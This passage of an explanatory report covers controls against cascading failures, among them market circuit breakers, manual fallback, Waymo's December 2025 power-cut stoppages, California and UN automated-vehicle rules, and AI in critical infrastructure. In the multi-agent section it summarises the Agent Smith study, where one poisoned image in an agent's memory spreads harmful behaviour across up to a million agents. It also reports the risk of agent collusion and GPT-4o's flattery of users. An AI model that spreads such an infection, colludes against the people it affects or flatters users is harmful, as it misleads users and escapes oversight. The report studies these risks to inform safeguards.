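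L3Harris restored stability with a digital form of islanding, blocking traffic from El Dorado and from a site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had finished similar work three weeks earlier. Technicians also switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers, which removed one way for the same failure to start elsewhere.

### Stopping flights and trades

The ground stop was itself a control, because it kept more aircraft from taking off while controllers worked with unreliable equipment. The roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air all landed safely. But halting an activity disrupts everyone who was counting on it. Crews and aircraft ended the day in the wrong cities, and airlines cancelled more than 6,600 of the 41,000 flights scheduled for the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What to know about flights after the U.S. nationwide ground stop* (2026).

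Stock exchanges use automatic halts to slow logical cascades, in which falling prices lead people to sell and their selling lowers prices further. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent they close until the next day. The pause gives traders time to look for errors, raise money and decide whether shares are worth buying at the lower prices.

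Very short halts can work. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in a leading share-index contract for five seconds. An official inquiry by two US regulators found that buyers returned during the pause and the contract's price soon began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes because the halt did not cover them.

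A halt can also speed up the selling it is meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5 per cent fall and a full closure after 7 per cent. Because the thresholds were so close, traders who feared being locked in had reason to sell quickly after the pause. Trading closed early on two of the first four days, once within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the rule. The market was already falling, so it is unclear exactly how much the rule added to the selling.

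### Going back to manual operation

Operators switch to manual work when they can no longer trust or use an automatic system. Manual work usually breaks the digital connection through which a failure spreads, but it is slow. When British staff entered flight plans by hand in 2023, the backlog would have grown by at least 640 plans in every busy hour if managers had not also cut departures. In Dallas, the FAA used other methods to release flights from their gates, which American Airlines described as extremely slow.

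Manual control is least useful when a cascade takes seconds. At 12:32 on the day of Spain's blackout, about 58 per cent of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and could not do so in time. People were more effective after the CrowdStrike update because a crashed computer does not get worse before someone fixes it. Staff still had to visit many machines one at a time to delete the faulty file.

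### Measured spread among AI agents

AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can create new connections of all these kinds when they exchange messages, trade or share tools. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes three dangers: miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way; conflict between agents with different goals; and collusion, in which agents cooperate against the interests of the people they affect. Any of these can occur even if each agent passed its own safety tests.

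Most of the report's large-scale scenarios are projections, but it also presents small experiments. In one, a language model repeatedly rewrote news articles, each time working from the previous version. After eight rewrites, the share of factual questions that a reader could answer correctly from the text had fallen from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent. A loss of 6 per cent at each rewrite is enough to produce this drop, so no single rewrite has to do much damage.

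*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) simulated a deliberate attack on up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs and stored images from their conversations. One altered image, placed in a single agent's memory, made that agent behave harmfully and pass the image to its partners. The image reached nearly all the agents within a few dozen rounds.

Their equations show when such an infection dies out. Let *β* be the chance that an infected agent passes the image on when it opens a conversation, and *γ* the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. Half the agents open conversations in each round, so early on an infected agent infects *β*/2 others per round. It stays infected for 1/*γ* rounds on average. In terms of the branching model,

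*R* = *β*/(2*γ*)

If *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.1, *R* is 4 and the infection spreads. If the agents cleared their memories often enough to raise *γ* to 0.5, *R* would fall to 0.8, and one infected agent would lead to an expected total of five infected agents. The experiment favored the attacker because all the agents used the same underlying model and the researchers had designed the image with full access to it.

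The arrangement of agents also affects how far ordinary mistakes spread. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made agents in small teams unreliable and measured how much worse the teams performed. Teams in which one agent directed the others lost 5.5 per cent of their performance, while two other arrangements lost 10.5 and 23.7 per cent. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. By their measure, agents that worked separately without checking one another amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent coordinated the work.

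Both results support using a coordinator that can catch errors, although a coordinator can also pass its own mistakes to the entire team. The teams were small and worked on test problems under one owner, so the results are poor evidence about what thousands of agents from competing companies would do.

### Many users of the same few models

Companies that never communicate can still fail together if their agents rely on the same model. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different language models often choose the same wrong answer, which suggests that buying models from several suppliers would only partly help. Hammond and colleagues also warn about this lack of variety.

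In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that financial firms using similar models could take similar positions and then all sell during market stress. That warning was a projection, but Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested a narrower question in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) by putting language models through a classic laboratory experiment on herd behaviour. The models followed the crowd less than human participants had and relied more on their own information, but some herded when the researchers told them to maximise profit. The result weakens the claim that AI traders will copy one another, but it does not address the danger that traders sharing a model will independently reach the same wrong conclusion.

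Outages are a more immediate concern. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all had trouble within a few hours. TechCrunch suggested that people who could not use ChatGPT had overwhelmed the other two, but the companies did not confirm this. If that was the cause, the link was logical, and a company that planned to switch suppliers in an emergency would have found the spare capacity already taken by others with the same plan. An N−1 rule for AI services would therefore have to count the spare capacity of the whole market, which no single customer can see.

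The other controls in this section have rough equivalents for AI agents. An operator could limit how fast agents act, cut off a group that behaves strangely, or pause all of them. Few published tests show how well these measures work outside small experiments.

Staged release is further along, because developers already try new models on a few users first. OpenAI did this before updating its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025. The small group of users seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it widely and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. This fault was harder to detect than a computer crash because the trial relied partly on whether users liked the answers, and people often like being flattered.

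## Conditions for putting automated vehicles on public roads

California law requires staged release for driverless taxis. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) tightened the requirements for these stages on 28 April 2026. Cars must now cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase and heavy trucks 500,000, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Most of the evidence about these controls comes from Alphabet's Waymo because it runs by far the largest driverless taxi service in the United States.

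### The operational design domain

The *operational design domain* is the stated conditions under which an automated system may operate. For a taxi these might be a district, certain types of road, a speed range and certain kinds of weather. The manufacturer names the domain in its application, and the DMV issues a permit if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. Extending the area takes a new approval. A second agency then reviews the company's plan for keeping passengers safe. California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records how Waymo's territory grew:

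| Area | DMV approval | Passenger approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | August 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 2024 | March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 2025 | May 2025 |
| More of northern and southern California, and a new vehicle | November 2025 | August 2026 |

Gradually expanding the operating domain, the conditions in which automated vehicles may drive, lets regulators watch the vehicles in one place before they appear in the next. But the domain is defined around a single vehicle, so it can exclude snow or freeways but does little to address hundreds of vehicles meeting the same difficulty at once. Conditions also change inside the permitted area. A freeway lane open in the morning may be a construction zone at night, and the vehicle has to detect the change.

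When Waymo applied to expand to San Diego, the city's public transport agency raised the concern that stopped vehicles in its fleet would block streets and trolley tracks, as they had blocked streets in San Francisco two months earlier. The commission's staff replied that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that local control was a policy question for another proceeding. They asked Waymo to explain its procedures for large disruptions, and then approved the expansion.

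### Building a safety case

The 2026 rules also require a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with setting a single performance threshold. The manufacturer has to work out what would make its vehicle safe enough and justify that conclusion.

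Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists the parts of a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a company claims that its driverless taxis pose no unreasonable risk in San Francisco. It divides the claim into smaller ones until it can support each with evidence. One smaller claim might be that the taxis cross junctions safely when the traffic lights are out. The argument is that a taxi treats the junction as a four-way stop and requests confirmation from staff when its confidence is low. For evidence, the company offers simulations, track tests, records of earlier power cuts and figures on how quickly staff answer.

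A reviewer should identify the argument's assumptions. This one assumes that somebody answers quickly, and response times recorded during small power cuts support that assumption only for cuts of that size.

Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people. Some AI developers have now borrowed the format. The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, which is an obvious weakness. In 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors, partly because its writers had assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe.

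### Remote assistance and the safe stop

California distinguishes between two remote jobs. A *remote driver* does some or all of the driving in real time, while a *remote assistant* gives the vehicle advice or a new goal as its software continues to drive. Remote drivers need a dedicated permit, but assistants need only a driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The licence can be foreign, so assistants may work abroad, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

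If the vehicle still cannot continue, it falls back to a *minimal risk condition*, usually a controlled stop. Manufacturers now have to describe how the vehicle reaches this condition, and how it will stop if the driving software itself has failed. Shutting down the driving system while the vehicle is moving is dangerous. In October 2021, a diagnostic check in a Pony.ai test vehicle wrongly flagged a harmless rounding difference as an error in the vehicle's position. The driving system shut down, and the vehicle crashed into a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

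A controlled stop can also be dangerous, depending on where it happens. A taxi that stops in a junction, for example, may block a fire engine. The UN groups that write vehicle rules have not settled how to regulate these stops. In October 2026, the British government sent one of the groups a paper on what should count as a controlled stop, how to judge its risk and what the vehicle must do afterwards, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

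### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

For several hours the vehicles coped by treating dark traffic lights as four-way stops, sometimes asking a remote assistant to confirm that they could go. They crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At about 5 p.m. the requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and the assistants fell behind. Some vehicles waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

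The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The vehicle drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of them. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic.

A small model shows why a fleet can cope for hours and then seize up. Suppose there are *N* vehicles, each drives for *T* minutes on average between requests, and the assistants together can answer *M* requests a minute. The assistants keep up as long as

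*N*/*T* ≤ *M*

A backlog forms above that limit. Waiting vehicles make no new requests, so the backlog stops growing when the moving vehicles make only *M* requests a minute. At that point, *MT* vehicles are moving and the other *N* − *MT* are standing still.

A hypothetical fleet of 800 vehicles has assistants who together can answer 10 requests a minute. On a normal day each vehicle sends a request every two hours, so about seven arrive each minute and waits are short. In a power cut each vehicle sends a request every 40 minutes, so 20 arrive each minute. The backlog grows until 400 vehicles are standing still, and each request then takes 40 minutes to answer. With the same assistants, a fleet of 400 would just have kept up.

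Hiring assistants in proportion to the fleet does not remove the problem. With 1,600 vehicles and twice the staff, 800 vehicles would be standing still. Normal staffing relies on vehicles needing help at different times, but in a power cut they all need it at once. It is still sensible for any one vehicle to check with an assistant before crossing a dark junction, because a delay of a few seconds matters far less than a collision.

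The city dealt with most of the consequences. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked buses and a fire crew. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that Waymo provides for them, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Too many people needed Waymo's staff at once, so the hotline failed for much the same reason as remote assistance.

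The city's records cannot fully separate the harm the vehicles caused from the harm the power cut would have caused anyway. They are also incomplete, because crews had more urgent work than filling in reports. Suspending a service does not clear the vehicles already stopped in the road, and reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

There had been a warning during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

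### What the company and the regulators changed

Waymo made two main changes. An alarm now alerts its managers when requests about dark signals rise sharply, so they can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the vehicles more context so that they send fewer requests. In the model, this lengthens *T*. It also removes some human checks, and a wrong mark would mislead every vehicle in the region.

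Since 1 July 2026, automated vehicle companies in California have had to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. City officials can also close an area to the vehicles, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. These rules would have helped during the December power cut, but the state legislature passed the law behind them before it, in 2024, after complaints about earlier blockages.

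Companies must also report every "immobilization" and say whether several vehicles were stuck at once. The term is narrowly defined as a vehicle stopping in a traffic lane and then needing retrieval or a human driver. By Waymo's figures, at most about 64 of the 1,593 stops would qualify, because the rest ended when the vehicle drove on. The Public Utilities Commission collects data on all stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims the details are confidential, so San Francisco does not know where the vehicles stopped or for how long.

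San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. The European Commission has similarly proposed that the UN rules require a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. A California state senator has introduced a bill to limit how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. This limit would help in the next power cut only if lawmakers based it on the number of requests operators receive on a bad day.

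### Cruise and the missing seconds of video

Cruise, which General Motors owned, lost its permits over an accident involving one of its vehicles. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi and fled. The taxi hit her and stopped, then moved off again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's later recall notice, the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi was pulling over out of traffic. Pulling over was a fallback meant to make the vehicle safe, but it caused some of the harm.

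The DMV said that Cruise had shown it video of the crash only up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play the whole recording over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Three weeks after the crash, the DMV took away the permits. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had also given federal investigators a false report. Cruise never again carried passengers without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding the service.

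Cruise recalled its vehicles to correct the software error. The damage to its relationship with the DMV was harder to repair, because the agency judges vehicles largely on what their manufacturers tell it. The government in the MILTON study would have depended on its AI for crash data in the same way. California now requires crash reports from every permit holder, and the DMV can restrict a company that fails to answer a request for information.

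The two companies' disclosures after problems differed considerably. Waymo told the commission how many long stops its fleet had made but kept confidential the details the city would need to check its account.

### Recalls and the freeway ban

In August 2023, after Cruise vehicles had blocked emergency crews, the DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke the permit. It instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. The 2026 rules let the DMV limit the number of vehicles, their hours, the area or the type of road, or require a person in the vehicle.

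The California DMV used this power on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles after several had driven into closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A recall of driverless taxis can mean new software for the entire fleet. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year, but the recall had not solved the problem. On 5 November, three of its vehicles entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, and a day later another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

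Nobody was hurt on Route 101. Three vehicles made the same mistake in the same place, as one would expect if they all run the same software, and a fourth might well have done the same. Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets in California, and it has also suspended freeway rides in other states. The DMV says the ban will last until the company shows that its corrections work.

### Who decides elsewhere

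In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for vehicles, collects crash reports and oversees recalls. The states decide who may drive on their roads, and cities in California cannot veto the state's decisions. NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary. The agency is collecting comments until July 2027 on a new version, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and construction zones.

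Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue traffic violation notices to manufacturers of driverless vehicles. Companies have 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notices carry no fine.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers authorise self-driving vehicles, which must drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers, and makes a company answerable for how each vehicle drives. Taxi-like services also need the consent of the local licensing authority, which is the kind of local control San Diego wanted. In 2025 the government said it would open permits for pilot passenger services in spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

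The UN rules have two versions because they belong to two treaties. Countries voted for both on 24 June 2026, but as of late 2026 the version under the 1958 treaty, UN Regulation 185, is neither adopted nor in force. Many headlines, including CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, wrongly described both as adopted. In a notice on 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the 1958 treaty's 62 parties six months to object. The regulation will be adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, object. None of the countries that voted in June opposed it, so it will probably take effect at the end of January 2027.

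The 1958 treaty commits its member countries, including the United Kingdom, to accept one another's vehicle approvals. The United States and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such requirement. Its version of the rules binds manufacturers only where a country writes it into national law. Both versions rely more on safety cases, audits of how a company manages safety, and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*.

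### What crash rates leave out

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, described the method behind such comparisons in a 2025 journal article. They compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles in four metropolitan areas, up to January 2025, with human crash rates on ordinary streets in the same areas, and found that Waymo had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. They left out freeways, where the DMV has since found an imminent hazard.

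An earlier comparison of insurance claims found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's vehicles led to 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Staff of Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re wrote it, so it was not independent either, but it reached a similar conclusion using claims data instead of police records.

These results are good evidence that the vehicles have fewer ordinary crashes on the streets where they drive. However, total crashes can rise as a fleet grows, even if the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, although the rate per million miles is falling.

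Deaths are too rare to support firm conclusions about the safety of automated vehicles. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so an automated fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that its death rate was lower.

More miles of driving help to estimate the risk of rare accidents that strike one vehicle at a time. They help much less with events that strike a whole fleet, because those estimates depend on how many power cuts, storms and faulty updates the fleet has been through. Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes in 100 million miles. An automated fleet drives that distance every year and usually has four, but each year there is a one-in-ten chance of a software fault that causes 50 more in a single evening. Its true average is nine a year, less than half the human figure.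 But there is a 59 per cent chance that the fault does not appear in the first five years, in which case the recorded average for that period will be four.

Even with the correct average, a hospital would not know to prepare for 50 casualties at once. The December power cut barely appears in crash statistics, because they don't count a taxi that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes without crashing.

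## Conditions for using AI in critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure depends on *operational technology*, the computers and equipment that monitor and run physical processes such as power and water supply. The conditions for using AI in this technology deal largely with how people will run the service without the AI. A driverless taxi that loses contact with its remote assistants can stop, even if it blocks the road, but a waterworks has to keep treating water and a power grid has to keep supply and demand in balance whether or not the AI works.

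### Forecasts, advice and direct control

AI helps British energy, water and transport companies forecast demand, optimise operations and detect anomalies, according to *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a paper from the technology trade association techUK. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* reports that utilities also use AI to balance electrical loads. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* describes recent tools in which several AI agents help staff make decisions.

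In most of these uses, a person stands between the AI's output and the equipment. Under direct control, the output itself moves a valve or changes a setting. In an example Google has described, its AI recommended settings for cooling data centres in 2016, and by 2018 it was choosing them itself every five minutes. A local control system checked each instruction against its own safety limits, and staff could take over at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent, although it gave up some possible savings by confining the AI to a narrower range than the equipment allowed.

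*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sorts AI uses by how close they are to the equipment. Nine agencies from the United States and six allied countries wrote the guidance, which is not legally binding.

| Part of the system | What it contains | Typical AI use |
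|---|---|---|
| Equipment and local controllers | Sensors, valves and the small computers that regulate them | Small trained models that spot anomalies or hold a process in a safe state |
| Supervision of a process or site | Control-room screens and stores of past measurements | Early warning of faults, maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
| Business networks | Office computers and company-wide planning | Language models and AI agents that work on exported data |

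Reliable figures on AI adoption in power and water are hard to find. In December 2026, techUK was still asking the British government to map where essential services use AI and who is responsible for it. In the United States, a complete count is harder because private companies make up about 80 per cent of critical infrastructure owners and operators, according to OpenMined.

Data on AI use are better for finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed about 120 British financial firms in 2024, and 75 per cent already used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55 per cent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. These figures are weak evidence of how far water companies have gone with AI, because banks do not operate physical equipment such as pumps.

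### Which functions an AI may perform

Suppose a waterworks wants to use AI in chlorine dosing. Too little chlorine lets bacteria survive, and too much can harm people who drink the water. CISA and its partners would have the company first ask whether established technology already does the job, since AI adds equipment, connections and new ways to fail.

If the company goes ahead, it must decide which kind of AI to use for which functions. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. These models can invent plausible information, and they usually have some built-in randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. The waterworks might let a language model draft maintenance reports, use a simpler predictive model to forecast how much chlorine the water will need, and leave emergency shutdown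 to conventional equipment.

The functions an AI system is permitted to perform may also have to depend on conditions. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI built to handle ordinary statistical variation struggles with cascading failures and crises outside its training. It proposes four modes of human oversight and matches them to sectors by task complexity, risk level and the severity of consequences. A waterworks' dosing model trained on data from ten ordinary years could be useful on most days but become dangerous after a flood washes sewage into the reservoir. The waterworks could require staff to take over dosing during a flood, much as a driverless taxi's operational design domain keeps it off snowy roads.

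### Data that flows only outwards

An AI system outside the plant needs measurements from inside it, and a connection that carries measurements out may also let an intruder in. CISA and its partners recommend that the plant push data out to the AI, so the AI never has standing access to the control network. A company can enforce this with a data diode, a device whose hardware transmits in only one direction.

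In the example, the plant copies its flow rates and chlorine readings to the business network. The AI reads the copy and produces a forecast, which an operator enters by hand. Someone who takes over the AI cannot send commands to the pumps, but can still give the operator false advice. The exported records could also help an attacker learn how the plant works.

One-way flow rules out direct control from outside. A company that wants the AI to set the dose itself must either run the model inside the control network or open a path inwards, and then it relies more heavily on its other controls.

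### Limits the model cannot change

In February 2021, an operator at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, rise from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He immediately changed it back. Officials first blamed an intruder, but a former city manager later said an employee had probably made a mistake.

A fixed limit would have worked in either case. The small computer that runs the dosing pump can reject any setting above a maximum that engineers have written into it, whether the instruction comes from an intruder, an employee or an AI. Engineers should keep the limit where the AI cannot edit it. They can also limit how fast a setting may change, which gives staff time to notice a bad trend.

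Limits on single settings can still allow dangerous combinations. Closing a valve and running a pump at full speed may each be safe, but doing both at once can burst a pipe. Engineers therefore also need limits on combinations, and can identify these limits with a method such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

### Approval by a person

CISA and its partners distinguish between passive AI, which makes recommendations, and active AI, which influences control directly. They suggest putting passive recommendations through the company's existing change-approval procedure. They urge caution with active systems, because a problem can escalate before operators know about it, and advise adding points at which a person has to intervene.

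Requiring an operator to approve an AI's output protects people only if the operator has enough time and information to reject it. The guidance suggests checking the output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or the operator's senses. At a waterworks, a technician could test a water sample by hand before accepting an unusual chemical dose.

False alarms can weaken this protection. Suppose the AI checks 1,000 pumps and valves every day, and one of them develops a fault every ten days. If the AI catches 95 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy machines, it raises about ten false alarms a day and a true one every ten or eleven days. Roughly one alarm in 100 is real, so staff would soon have good reason to ignore the alarms. This is why the agencies tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

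### Returning to operation without AI

Operators should decide in advance when the AI must hand over control. CISA and its partners call for performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual work, and for written procedures to bypass or replace the AI. The waterworks might return to its old dosing program whenever measured chlorine differs from the forecast by more than a set amount for an hour. A faulty chlorine sensor would give the old program wrong readings too, so the company also needs a second sensor or regular hand tests.

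In a cyberattack, operators would lose other systems as well as the AI. CISA's CI Fortify initiative, launched in May 2026, asks them to plan for *isolation* (Collins, 2026, *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). They would disconnect their operational technology from outside suppliers, telecommunications networks and their own business systems while continuing to serve their most important customers. They would also practise restoring damaged systems while isolated. An AI that runs in a supplier's data centre would be unavailable during isolation, so staff have to rehearse without it.

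### Knowing where the AI is

Operators can switch off or replace AI only if they know they have it. Most operators of essential services buy AI rather than build it, according to techUK, and some industrial devices now come with AI built in and need an internet connection to work. The joint guidance recommends that operators keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them.

The rest of the information has to come from suppliers. CISA and its partners want contracts to cover which AI features a product contains, where the models run, what happens to the operator's data and how the operator can turn the features off. Suppliers should also tell customers when they learn that their AI can give improper advice. With a good inventory, an operator might find that three products from three suppliers depend on the same language model, a common cause of failure that it could not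 see from any single contract.

Testing should begin away from the live plant and move to realistic equipment before the AI is used in production. The criteria for passing are less clear. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office computing, and they leave open whether current tools for explaining an AI's decisions are good enough for operational technology.

### How the 2024 framework divided responsibility

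The waterworks cannot meet all these conditions alone. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to divide the work among five groups in its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, released in November 2024. The tasks it gives them are voluntary. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, the framework covers attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install AI. The examples below come from Morrison Foerster and another law firm, Alston & Bird.

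| Group | Examples of its tasks |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing suppliers | Check the supply chain for hardware and software; agree backup plans with customers who run critical services |
| AI developers | Test for failures and dangerous capabilities; support independent assessment of higher-risk models |
| Infrastructure owners and operators | Keep people involved in consequential decisions; tell the public how they use AI |
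| Civil society, including universities and unions | Help develop standards; inform the public and policymakers |
| Government bodies | Fund responsible AI practices; avoid discriminatory uses |

This division of responsibilities is sensible because each group controls something the others do not. A waterworks cannot inspect how a developer trained a model, and the developer does not know what a wrong chemical dose would do in that town. But because the framework is voluntary, the waterworks can compel a cloud supplier to write the backup plan only through a contract, and a small utility has little bargaining power.

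Digital Policy Alert's *DHS roles and responsibilities framework for Artificial Intelligence in critical infrastructure* lists the framework as adopted, and a September 2026 commentary, SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, still recommends it as a reference. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) ended the board of company leaders and outside experts that DHS had consulted on the framework, along with the main council through which government and infrastructure companies coordinated, from 7 March 2025. The notice did not withdraw the framework. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CISA set up new councils in July 2026, initially for two years, that draw on the old council's experience.

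### The case for acting before AI is embedded

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on a year of research, argues that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is building safeguards. As a precedent, it cites utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

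The three authors are particularly concerned that the grid increasingly relies on AI, while AI itself relies on power, water, data centres and telecommunications. A blackout could cut a grid company's connection to the remote AI it needs to plan its recovery. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in or reverse the change. A handful of private companies supply much of the technology, a concentration the authors had already examined in a 2024 paper on cloud computing.

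They urge governments, businesses and other organisations to apply established practice for making new technology resilient, and to do so now. They argue that the boom in AI investment is strong enough to cover the cost. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky had earlier proposed more specific measures, which were to map, strengthen and stress-test the systems that AI depends on, to check that the failure of one component does not bring down the rest.

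The power grid provides good evidence for the argument about timing, since PJM is now trying to change protection settings at data centres that have already connected. The argument is weaker for AI that is easy to remove, such as a demand forecast that a company can stop using in a day. It is strongest for AI that changes control logic or replaces experienced staff, since hiring and training new staff could take years.

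### Whether people can still take over

In 1983, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. Operators must still handle the hardest cases, but they get little practice because machines do the routine work. CISA and its partners list the loss of manual skill as a risk of AI, but the best measurements of this loss come from aviation and medicine.

In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. With the automation off, the pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but largely intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Waterworks drills therefore need to have staff practise working out the chemical dose as well as turning valves by hand.

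Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before and some after the centres introduced an AI that points out possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in workload or patients may also have contributed to the drop.

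Manual operation can work well where people still know how to do it. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored supply within about six hours. The companies had staff used to manual switching, whom a more automated company might lack.

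Approving an AI's recommendations keeps operators involved, but it gives them less practice than making the decisions themselves. A company can measure how well staff work without the AI by switching it off for a supervised shift and recording how long they take and what they get wrong. If staff at a water treatment plant need three hours to set a safe chemical dose and the town's tanks hold two hours of water, the company learns that an AI outage could leave the town without safe water, and can correct the problem before one happens.

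### Whether another model can take over

A supplier's outage can last longer than a work shift. Microsoft was down for a day in November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times column *How AI Can Prevent More System Outages*. An attacker can also use up a customer's quota by flooding the customer's AI tools with requests.

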